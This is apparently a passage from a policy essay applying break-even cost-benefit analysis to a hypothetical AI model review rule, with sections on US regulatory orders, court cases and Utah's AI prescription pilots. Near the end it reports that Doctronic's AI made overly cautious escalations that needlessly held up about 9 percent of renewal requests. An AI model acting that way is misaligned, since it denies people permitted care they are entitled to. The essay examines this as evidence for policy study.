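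A rival can also undo the benefit of waiting by releasing a similar capability. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that criminals get an equally harmful capability from another source during the year of testing. Waiting then prevents only half of the expected damage and is worth $4 billion, compared with $8 billion for immediate release. Immediate release is the better choice if that chance exceeds 10 percent. But if ordinary users can also get the capability from the other source, they lose less from the delay, and waiting is worth $8.5 billion at a 50 percent chance. An analyst therefore has to ask both whether alternatives exist and who would have access to them.

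*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) builds this into a model of when to publish an AI model's weights. It weighs the yearly loss from delay against the harm that accumulates before and after release, and allows the developer to give selected defenders early access during the delay. The review rule could also allow early access. If security teams at hospitals and banks could use a new model while reviewers were still testing it, they would have up to six months to fix weaknesses before attackers got it, and the public would lose fewer of the model's benefits.

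## Testing the rule when some effects have no number

The review rule's costs now have rough estimates, but its main benefit, a lower chance of a catastrophe, has none. In such cases agencies use break-even analysis, calculating how large the missing benefit would have to be to equal the costs and then judging whether it is likely to be that large. The same test works for missing costs. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) uses the example of a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of quantifiable costs. The unquantified costs would have to exceed $5 million for total costs to outweigh the benefits.

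The 2003 Circular A-4, which American agencies now follow again, calls this a "threshold" analysis. It says agencies should do one whenever unquantified effects are likely to be important, and should explain which of those effects matter most and why.

### Break-even in practice

The law professor Cass Sunstein ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, when agencies often sent it rules whose benefits they could not value. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) collects examples of how agencies used break-even analysis.

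| Rule or proposal | Yearly cost | What would cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Readers for port workers' identity cards | $26.5 million | Preventing one average terrorist attack every 131 years |
| Controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, used in bombs | $95.5 million | Preventing one attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing every 14 years |
| Ban on hand-held phones for commercial drivers | $12.1 million | Two fewer deaths a year |
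| Standards to prevent rape in prisons | $468.5 million | 1,671 fewer victims a year |

The phone ban is the easiest to judge, because police record crashes and researchers have studied how phones distract drivers. The threshold for the card readers looks lower still, but nobody has data on attacks that card readers prevented. A low threshold means that a rule has to achieve little, but it isn't evidence that the rule will achieve even that. Sunstein similarly criticizes the prison standards. The Justice Department calculated that preventing 1,671 cases would be enough, but he argues that it should also have explained why it expected to prevent that many.

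Sunstein recommends looking first for a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a rule to protect water quality costs $200 million. If it modestly improves 20 small ponds, the agency has to defend spending $10 million on each. If it improves 200,000 lakes and rivers, the agency has to defend spending only $1,000 on each, which is much easier. Agencies can also compare an effect with one they have already valued. When he was writing, they valued preventing a death at about $9 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. For example, a willingness to pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying implies that value. Preventing a nonfatal injury should be worth less.

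An agency with neither a bound nor a comparison can still state the assumptions under which the rule would be worthwhile. Sunstein concedes that an agency that goes ahead on this basis is relying on a hunch or choosing to be cautious, though people can at least see and dispute its assumptions.

The unit an agency picks can make a threshold look trivial. The Justice Department calculated that one requirement for accessible toilets would break even if wheelchair users valued the added safety and dignity at just under 5 cents a visit, and another at about $2.20. Sunstein points out that $2 a visit comes to $1,200 a year for an employee who makes 600 visits. The review rule's $4.2 billion a year can likewise be stated as about 3 cents a day for each person in a country of 340 million.

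Even specialists make mistakes in such conversions. The 2014 draft of Sunstein's article gives the cost of a rule that takes $3 a day from every American as over $3 billion a year, when it would be roughly $350 billion. In the same draft, Sunstein defends a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars, whose costs exceeded its measured benefits by about $200 million. He adds $30 of easier driving for each of 60,000 cars and gets $180 million. The correct product is $1.8 million, and reaching $180 million would take 6 million cars.

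Break-even analysis also suits smaller effects of AI rules. When a customer opts out of an automated loan decision, the lender in the earlier Californian example spends half an hour of staff time, or about $21, on a human decision. If human decisions are otherwise no better or worse, the right to opt out is worth its cost if the people who use it value it at $21 or more. A survey could test whether they do.

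### The review rule's totals

Compliance ($0.2 billion) and delay ($4 billion) together cost $4.2 billion a year, or more if unknown uses count. Suppose the review guards against a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Dividing the yearly cost by the size of the loss gives the reduction in yearly probability that the rule must achieve:

| Unknown uses, as a multiple of known ones | Yearly cost | Cut needed in yearly probability | Same as preventing one catastrophe every | Same as preventing this many deaths a year, at $9 million each |
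|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.2 billion | 0.42 percentage points | 238 years | 467 |
| 1 | $8.2 billion | 0.82 percentage points | 122 years | 911 |
| 5 | $24.2 billion | 2.42 percentage points | 41 years | 2,689 |

The reductions are in percentage points, so a reduction of 0.42 lowers a 1 percent yearly risk to 0.58 percent. The $1 trillion loss is invented, like the other figures, and equals the value of preventing about 110,000 deaths. If the loss were $10 trillion, the rule would need to reduce the risk by only a tenth as much.

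If the agency can put a value on preventing some ordinary harms, it should first subtract that value from the rule's cost. For example, if the review prevented $1 billion of fraud a year, the remaining cost would be $3.2 billion, and the rule would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.32 percentage points.

The reduction depends on how likely the catastrophe is without the rule and on the share of dangerous models that the review would stop. The lower that share, the higher the risk has to be for the rule to break even:

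| Share of the risk that the review removes | Yearly risk needed, multiple of 0 | Multiple of 1 | Multiple of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53% | 1.03% | 3.03% |
| 50% | 0.84% | 1.64% | 4.84% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 24.2% |

This table separates disagreement about the yearly risk, such as doubt that AI could do such damage, from disagreement about the share removed, such as doubt that reviewers would catch the danger. The review covers only models released in the country that adopts it. If half of the risk comes from models released elsewhere, a review that catches 80 percent of the danger at home removes only 40 percent of the total. A catastrophe that the review only delays by six months hardly counts as prevented.

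An analyst can also assume a level of protection and solve for the value of unknown uses, the number with the least evidence behind it. If the rule cuts the yearly risk by 1 percentage point, its protection is worth $10 billion a year, and the rule is worthwhile unless unknown uses are worth more than about 1.5 times the known ones. That threshold is 0.2 times if the rule cuts the risk by 0.5 points, and about 6.5 times if it cuts the risk by 3 points.

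Passing the test shows only that a rule is better than nothing. An agency must also compare the rule with other options, since Executive Order 12866 asks for the greatest net benefit. A one-month review would cost $0.87 billion a year, or $3.33 billion less than the six-month one. Suppose, as before, that the shorter review removes 50 percent of the risk and the longer one 80 percent. If the yearly risk is 0.8 percent, both pass:

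| | Protection | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month review | $4.0 billion | $0.87 billion | $3.13 billion |
| Six-month review | $6.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

The extra five months prevent another $2.4 billion of expected damage but cost $3.33 billion. They would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were above about 1.1 percent, twice the level at which the six-month review is worthwhile compared with doing nothing. An agency that compared the six-month review only with doing nothing would choose the worse rule.

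### Which number drives the result

Agencies spend much of their effort on compliance costs, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the rule. The table shows how each change affects the yearly total for the six-month review and for a two-week one, assuming compliance costs $20 million per release under either.

| Change | Six-month review | Two-week review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.2 billion | $0.51 billion |
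| Compliance cost halves | $4.1 billion (−2%) | $0.41 billion (−20%) |
| New models add half as much value | $2.2 billion (−48%) | $0.35 billion (−30%) |
| Unknown uses are worth as much as known ones | $8.2 billion (+95%) | $0.82 billion (+61%) |
| Unknown uses are worth five times as much | $24.2 billion (+476%) | $2.05 billion (+303%) |

Whether compliance costs $100 million or $200 million a year is worth debating for a two-week review but hardly matters for a six-month one. The value of new models matters a great deal in both cases, so an agency with a small research budget should spend it on estimating that value, perhaps through the survey suggested earlier, which would pay people to use six-month-old models.

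The result is just as sensitive to the estimate of protection. With a $1 trillion loss, each 0.1 percentage point of yearly risk that the review removes is worth $1 billion, five times the total compliance cost. The six-month rule has a net cost of $3.2 billion a year if the true reduction is 0.1 points and a net benefit of $5.8 billion if it is 1 point. Better cost estimates could not settle whether the rule is worthwhile while the risk reduction remains this uncertain.

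The main risk in relying on break-even analysis is that it could draw attention and money away from measuring benefits. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the method as long as it doesn't do this. He notes that the federal government has done much to fund the research that lets agencies quantify important kinds of benefit. An agency could easily calculate a threshold of 0.42 points and publish it every year without ever learning what reviewers catch.

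### What a cost cap leaves out

Since January 2025, new US federal rules have also had to fit a budget that counts only costs. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed that month, requires an agency to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings. Its stated aim is to reduce "the private expenditures required to comply with Federal regulations" (Federal Register, 2025). In the 2025 fiscal year, each agency's total cost after savings had to be significantly below zero. From 2026, OMB gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which can be positive or negative.

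A cap like this treats two rules that cost $4.2 billion a year the same, even if one prevents a trillion-dollar disaster and the other prevents nothing. The 0.42 points matter only in the separate test under Executive Order 12866. According to OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), that order still applies in full, and agencies must still weigh benefits as well as costs. An agency could therefore show that the review rule is worth having and still be unable to issue it without finding enough savings elsewhere.

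When a statute requires a rule by a set date, the agency can issue it first and find the offsets later. A rule whose main purpose is national security can be exempt, but only if OIRA also agrees that a further condition is met, such as that applying the order would be impracticable. An AI agency would have a strong incentive to describe its review as a security measure.

Lost products count in this system. An agency that removes a restriction on what people can make or buy may claim the full value of the activities the restriction prevented, which OMB defines as consumer plus producer surplus, minus fixed costs. Agencies must discount these sums at 7 percent over the whole period of a rule's effects. If the review rule lasted indefinitely, its cost in today's money would be about $60 billion, or $2.9 billion if the agency counted only compliance. What the agency counts therefore changes the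 offsets it has to find by a factor of about 20.

That choice also affects a later repeal. OMB says that savings from repealing a recent rule should generally not exceed the costs the agency first projected, unless credible new evidence shows that the projection was too low. An agency that left the delay out of its estimate when it adopted the review rule would lower the rule's projected cost, but might then find it hard to claim the delay as a saving on repeal.

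A test can also leave out the benefits of protection. The EPA had put numbers on health effects for about 30 years, but it did not do so in its January 2026 final rule on nitrogen oxide from gas turbines. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that the agency cited uncertainty about how pollution spreads, how it affects health and how to value early deaths. The EPA's published analysis gives money values for costs and savings to businesses, but only describes in words the illness and deaths that a stricter rule would have prevented.

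The EPA is right that those estimates are uncertain, but so are its cost estimates, as the record of past forecasts shows. A range would have shown readers both the uncertainty and the likely size of the effect. Leaving the numbers out makes it easy to treat the effect as zero. If an AI agency applied the same standard to the review rule, it would have to delete the $4 billion loss from delay, which rests on much weaker evidence than the health effects of air pollution.

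An OMB memo of October 2025 treats the gains from deregulation more generously. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, by former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro in The Regulatory Review, explains that agencies do not have to quantify certain benefits of repealing rules, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". The memo also cuts OIRA's review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, or 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. More freedom to build and use products is a real benefit, and some of it may never be quantified. But if officials can count that benefit without a number, they should be able to count a lower chance of catastrophe the same way.

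Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi want Congress to have one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate the effects of major rules and repeals. The estimates would not bind the president, but they would give the public a second set of figures from people who did not write the rule.

### Reviewers and courts

For a rule with effects above $1 billion a year, the 2003 Circular requires a formal analysis of uncertainty. The agency assigns probabilities to the main inputs, using expert judgement to fill gaps if needed, and calculates a range of results. The Circular warns against treating linked inputs as independent. Faster progress in AI probably raises both the value of new models and the danger from them. An analyst who drew the two numbers separately would produce many futures in which new models are very valuable but pose no danger, or are very dangerous but have little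 value.

When an agency cannot put a money value on a cost or saving, OMB's guidance on the cost cap requires the agency to explain why and ask the public for evidence. OMB then decides case by case how much weight to give the effect.

Practice is looser than the guidance suggests. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites an OMB report on 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly move money between people. Of these, 36.7 percent "did not quantify either costs or benefits". In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation* (2016), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner write that agencies sometimes report no value for a rule's benefits, or report one and add that it is incomplete. Nobody can then tell whether the missing part is large enough to justify the rule. Masur and Posner think this practice may be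 causing both too much regulation and too little.

After publication, people whom a federal rule harms can challenge it in court, where judges may strike down rules they find "arbitrary and capricious". The agency has to give reasons for its important choices, and judges usually do not redo its arithmetic. Three decisions by federal appeals courts show how they have treated missing numbers:

- In 2008, a court rejected fuel economy standards because the government had given no value to cutting carbon emissions. The right value was uncertain, but it was not zero.
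- In 2011, a court struck down a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. It found that the agency had not properly assessed the economic effects.
- In 2013, the same court upheld a rule requiring investment funds to report data, although the regulator had put no number on how much the data would help to prevent a financial crisis.

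An AI agency could probably defend the review rule without a precise probability of catastrophe if it explained the danger and why a review would reduce it. Its defense would be weaker if it left out the delay to users, which is an obvious and large effect. A repeal that ignored the lost protection would have the same weakness.

A court might also decide a case without considering the numbers. Judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so an agency that bases a review rule on an old law could lose solely because the court finds that the law doesn't authorize the rule.

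Scholars disagree about how strictly courts should require quantification. Coates, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, studied six financial rules, including limits on banks' trading and higher capital requirements, and concluded that analysts could only have "guesstimated" the rules' costs and benefits. He therefore opposes judges enforcing quantification. Sunstein replied in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that break-even analysis is useful precisely when knowledge has serious gaps.

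In Sunstein's example, a rule to reduce the risk of a financial meltdown might cost between $300 million and $5 billion, and published estimates of the cost of a meltdown run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. To break even, the rule must cut the risk by 1 in 30 if it is expensive and the meltdown mild, but by only 1 in 170,000 if it is cheap and the meltdown severe. Coates is right that no analyst can tell from this range whether the rule is justified, and a court that demanded a single figure would get an invented one. But publishing the range shows people that the result depends mostly on how bad a meltdown would be, so I agree with Sunstein that analysts should do the calculation and with Coates that judges shouldn't insist on a number.

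### Who should bear the doubt

If informed people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, someone has to decide what to do while they disagree. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for proof before acting against a serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree on the probability, and rely on the general view that it is above zero.

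Others would put the burden on regulators. The law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that governments should support research into making advanced AI safe rather than try to ban or heavily restrict it, partly because rivals would keep developing it. Some critics of regulation go further and want a presumption of liberty, which would bar an agency from acting until it shows that a rule's benefits justify its costs.

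Sunstein accepts neither default. In earlier work, he objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulating creates risks too. For example, a delayed AI model might have helped find a vaccine or fix a security flaw. He also calls a presumption of liberty arbitrary and potentially self-defeating when a rule could prevent an enormous loss, and compares such a rule to buying insurance. He thinks regulation "should not be a stab in the dark", so he hopes regulators will very rarely have to choose without any good basis, but he admits this may happen in a few cases.

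Druzin and colleagues answer the first objection. Under their version of the principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, which does not forbid everything. But it also gives no guidance on how much to do, such as whether a review should take two weeks or six months. A 1 in 100,000 annual risk of a $1 trillion loss is above zero, but removing it entirely is worth $10 million a year, half the cost of reviewing a single model.

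If extinction is counted as the deaths of 340 million people at $9 million each, the loss is about $3,000 trillion, and the review rule would break even by cutting the yearly risk by about 1 in 730,000. Even if unknown uses are worth five times the known ones, it would only need to cut the risk by about 1 in 126,000. Supporters of precaution can fairly say that people who put the risk at several percent need no finer estimate. But a two-year review would pass the same test, and a total ban might too, because with a loss that large nearly any restriction looks worthwhile if it helps at all.

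The rule should be judged by whether it reduces the risk of extinction on balance. If the review lowered the risk at home by 2 in a million a year but raised it by 3 in a million by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead, the rule would make extinction more likely. Nobody can measure either number, which seems to me the strongest argument against using the size of the stakes to decide whether to adopt the rule. The argument applies equally to people who say that slowing AI at home is too dangerous.

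For smaller catastrophes, offering more options makes the default less important. A six-month review must cut the risk of a $1 trillion loss by 0.42 percentage points to be worthwhile, so someone who thinks it would cut the risk by only 0.1 points should reject it. A two-week review must cut the risk by only about 0.05 points, so the same person should support it if they think it would be at least half as effective as the longer review.

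### A checklist for reviewers

- Has the analyst counted the same loss twice? If the $4 billion covers everything that users would pay for earlier access, it already includes the developers' sales. Adding their lost revenue counts that money again.
- Are some of the losses really transfers? When customers buy from a rival during the review, much of one developer's lost profit is another's gain. Fees follow the same logic. If developers pay $60 million to a public laboratory that uses $40 million worth of staff and equipment, the cost is $40 million.
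- Has a range turned into a single figure? The review rule's threshold is 0.42 points only if new models add $8 billion a year and unknown uses are worth nothing. If new models add $2 billion a year and compliance costs half as much as expected, it is 0.11 points. With unknown uses at five times the known ones, it is 2.42.
- Does the estimate include lost uses but not the harms that would have come with them? In the earlier example with both unknown uses and unknown harms, counting the harms cuts the rule's yearly cost from $24.2 billion to $12.2 billion.
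- Does the agency give a reason to think that the rule will reach its threshold? For the review rule, that means naming the dangers that reviewers could find in six months, and the tests that would find them.

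## Planning to check the estimate afterwards

The assessment of the review rule depends mainly on the agency's guesses about how much value new models add each year and what share of the danger reviewers catch. Once the rule is in force, the agency can learn something about both if it has decided beforehand what to record. Release dates, refusals and early uses are easy to record as they happen but often impossible to reconstruct five years later.

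### A plan written into the rule

Economists have mostly studied past rules for which data happened to exist, so Fraas and colleagues recommend that an agency publish a plan for later study in the final rule itself. The agency would name the outcomes it will measure, the period, the statistical methods, the comparison group and the data it needs, and would focus on the least certain parts of its original estimate. They also want the data published so that outsiders can do the study if the agency doesn't. For the review rule, this would make the value of new models the highest priority and compliance spending among the lowest.

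The plan has to start before the rule does, because the baseline can no longer be observed once developers adjust. Suppose new models used to reach the country one month after their release abroad, and under the rule they arrive after five months. The rule added four months, so the yearly loss is $8 billion × 4/12, or about $2.7 billion. An analyst without the earlier dates would attribute all five months to the rule and report $3.3 billion. One who assumed a six-month delay would report $4 billion.

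The estimate also needs separate figures for the first years. EPA often estimated costs only for years after a rule had taken full effect, and Fraas and colleagues think studying the phase-in would have helped with the renewable fuel rule, among others, because of early shortages and the need for training. Under the review rule, reviewers would be scarcest in the first year, so a five-year average would hide a long queue at the start.

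Agencies also change rules after adopting them. EPA did so for four of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues studied, which made it hard to compare their costs with the original forecasts. An agency can reduce this problem by keeping the original calculation and logging the date and expected effect of every amendment. For its greenhouse gas standards for cars, EPA rightly announced a midterm review when it issued the rule, and then carried it out.

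### Why agencies seldom do this

Every American administration since Jimmy Carter's has urged agencies to review their old rules. Lutter (2012), in *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy*, examined the plans that four agencies wrote after Barack Obama ordered them to measure actual results, and found that the plans mostly continued existing practice. Lutter, a former FDA deputy commissioner, attributes this to agencies judging their own rules, reviewing single rules instead of whole programmes, and rarely designing rules so that their effects can be measured. One EPA review took ten years and led to no changes, perhaps because nobody submitted a comment.

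The federal road safety agency is his exception. Police and insurers record crashes in enough detail for its analysts to compare cars built before a safety feature was required with cars built after. Nobody keeps such records on AI models and their users, so an AI agency would have to create them. It would need OMB's approval before sending the same questions to ten or more people outside government, and answering them would take developers' time, which is a compliance cost.

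### Creating a comparison group

Fraas and colleagues suggest looking for rules that start at different times, apply only in some regions or stop at a size threshold, since each leaves some firms uncovered for a while. The EU has created such a case by accident, because its postponed rules on high-risk AI will cover stand-alone systems eight months before systems built into products. During those months, researchers could compare launches of the two kinds of system. The comparison would be rough, because hiring tools and medical scanners are sold in different markets, and scanner makers will prepare before the rules apply to them.

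An agency that deliberately staggers dates can get a better estimate by assigning them at random. It can randomize users, since ten models a year are too few to divide into groups. Suppose the review rule let a random group of users have each model three months early. Being three months ahead is worth $2 billion a year in the running example, or $20 each if there are 100 million users. If the standard deviation of AI's value across users is $1,000 a year, the agency would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $20 difference. A trial with a few thousand people would probably miss the difference, and someone would cite the result as proof that delay loses no benefits.

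Thresholds allow a comparison without a lottery. California is phasing in its cybersecurity audits by revenue, starting with the largest firms, so for a year a firm with revenue of $110 million will need an audit and one with $90 million won't. Comparing such firms can show what audits do to firms of about that size. It can't show much about the effects on a start-up or Google, and some firms may hold down their revenue to stay below the threshold, as French firms seem to do with staff numbers.

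An expiry date gives researchers a second change to study, when the rule ends. It also forces the government to decide again, with new evidence if anyone has collected it. But the rise in releases after the review rule expired would be easy to misread. Five models would be waiting at that point, and developers would finish another five in the next six months, so releases would double from five to ten even though developers had been building models at the same speed throughout.

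Lutter favours tradable pollution permits partly because their price shows the current cost of compliance. Selling faster reviews could also produce a price. The FDA gives some companies vouchers that cut its target time for reviewing a drug from ten months to six, and the companies may sell them. One sold for $350 million in 2015, and several later ones for around $100 million. If an AI agency auctioned one faster review a year, the bids would show what the time was worth to developers. They would not include its value to users, and part of each bid would be for the chance to beat a rival, which is a transfer between developers rather than a benefit to society.

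A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement in which a regulator suspends a rule for particular firms, for a limited time and under supervision. It suits the study of forgone benefits especially well because the regulator can watch how people use a product that the rule had been blocking. The results are biased in the product's favor, though, because confident firms apply and officials pick the safest proposals. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, which is long enough that a waiver would be closer to repealing the rule for one firm than to running an experiment.

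### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an AI office in 2024 that can adjust a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months from the day customers can use the product, and the company must share data with outside auditors after removing patients' identities.

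Doctors' oversight loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's own account:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
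| 3 | Later patients | Review 10 percent each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These gates can identify a bad system, but passing them doesn't prove that a system is good. An AI that doctors would agree with only 92 percent of the time in the long run would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. Even if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100.

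The stages can also show how much advance approval by a doctor delays treatment and what harm it prevents. Analysts could compare waiting times and side effects before and after the change from stage 1 to stage 2, but the patients and the software may change at the same time. If the state kept sending a random fifth of stage 2 patients to a doctor first, analysts could properly compare them with the rest.

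Agreement with doctors doesn't measure how much patients gain. The pilot accepts only people with mild to moderate acne and sends severe cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A patient who would otherwise have gone untreated gains the full value of treatment, while one who would have seen a dermatologist saves a fee and a wait. The company could ask each patient at sign-up what they would have done otherwise. It charges a discounted $4.99 a month, so if the price later rises, the share who leave would also give the elasticity used in Hausman's formula.

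An earlier Utah pilot shows how easily the measurement of benefits can be put off. Since the turn of the year, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. At the launch, Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* listed timely refills, access, cost and safety among the measures of success. About three months in, Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence on benefits, because most of those measures were scheduled for later phases. Seven months into its 12-month term (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors approve every renewal. A pilot that stalls like this produces a safety record but no estimate of benefits. Measuring benefits from the first patient onward would avoid that.

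Doctronic did collect one useful number on lost benefits: doctors called 31 percent of its AI's clinical escalations overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases over the first five months and declined the rest. If every case it declined was a clinical escalation, it needlessly held up about 9 percent of all requests. In 3 percent of the cases where it recommended renewal, or about 2 percent of all requests, neither of two doctors agreed. Few safety reports include both kinds of error. The sample was small and the doctors worked for the company, though the state has begun an independent review.

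In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still checking every renewal and that the programme exists to gather data for the legislature. That defence depends on the quality of the data. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes stricter terms for another company, Legion, which must reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and 99 percent on the next 1,000, and must report both denied and accepted renewals every month. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October pilots also have outside evaluators.

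### Release dates in different countries

If we measure delay by comparing a product's release dates in different countries, the result depends on which countries we compare. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023, to most of the world in May and to the EU in July, so the EU was 16 weeks behind the United States but nine behind most other places. Regulation explains at least part of the delay, because the Irish data protection regulator said in June that Google had not yet given it the privacy assessment it wanted.

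Apple's case is harder to interpret. In June 2024 the company said it would keep its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. American iPhone users got the first features in October 2024, and EU users got them at the end of March 2025. The law probably did cause the delay on phones, because Europeans with Macs could use the features from October, and the Act's duties covered Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software.

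But the features worked only in English until the March update, which also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. A German speaker in Berlin who wanted them in German got them on the same day as one in Zurich, outside the EU. An English speaker in Dublin lost five months. So multiplying five months by the EU's whole population would overstate the loss several times over.

A company that blames a law for a delay may have other reasons, such as missing translations, scarce computing power or a plan to launch in its largest markets first. It may also hope that disappointed customers will put pressure on the regulator. When Meta withheld a Llama model from the EU in 2024, it still planned to release the model in Britain, whose data protection law was almost identical. This suggests that the text of the law was not the only reason, though regulators can enforce similar laws differently. Price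 can also be a motive, since the economist Patricia Danzon and colleagues found in 2005 that drug companies launched medicines later, or never, in countries where they expected low prices.

Sudden bans give clearer evidence of the benefits lost. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. In their first paper, on about 8,000 people, output halved for two working days and then recovered as Italians found ways round the block. In a later version, with about 36,000 people, less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. The results changed with the sample even in this clean experiment, and neither version shows the effect of losing a tool for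 six months.

### What to record for an AI rule

| Record | What it helps to estimate | Common trap |
|---|---|---|
| Dates each model was ready, entered review and came out, at home and abroad | Delay that the rule added | Ignoring gaps that existed before the rule |
| Applications refused or withdrawn, with reasons | Products lost after developers had built them | Counting a withdrawn model as lost when it returns under another name |
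| New firms, closures and funding | Discouraged entry | Blaming the rule for a worldwide slump |
| Uses that appear after release | Value that nobody listed in advance | Crediting the new model with uses an older one could support |
| Incidents at home and abroad, and flaws found in review | Protection | Reading better reporting as more harm |

The agency should ask developers the reason for each delay when it happens, and check the answer against facts that don't depend on the developer's word, such as which languages the product supported. To track new uses, it could sort a sample of conversations at release and again six and twelve months later. It should also keep a separate log of incidents abroad during the six-month wait, as evidence of what the delay helped the country avoid.

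### What remains unobservable

Even complete records of refusals and withdrawals would omit products that nobody tried to launch, for example because a founder read the rule and started a different company. Comparisons with other countries or between American states would also fail if developers responded to one large market's rule by slowing down everywhere.

Slow effects are hard to detect in the period most reviews cover. If the review rule cut the value that new models add by 5 percent, as in the earlier example, the shortfall after three years would be $1.2 billion. That is less than 2 percent of AI's $64 billion annual value by then, and ordinary survey errors would hide it. An unforeseen use that takes 15 years to develop would come too late for any review an agency is likely to fund.

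Prevented catastrophes are no easier to count. If the yearly risk is 0.8 percent without the review and 0.16 percent with it, the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is about 92 percent without the review and 98 percent with it. The agency would therefore learn little about the review's effect from ten years without a catastrophe. It could learn more from the flaws that reviewers found, and from whether the same flaws did any damage in countries where the model was released without a review.
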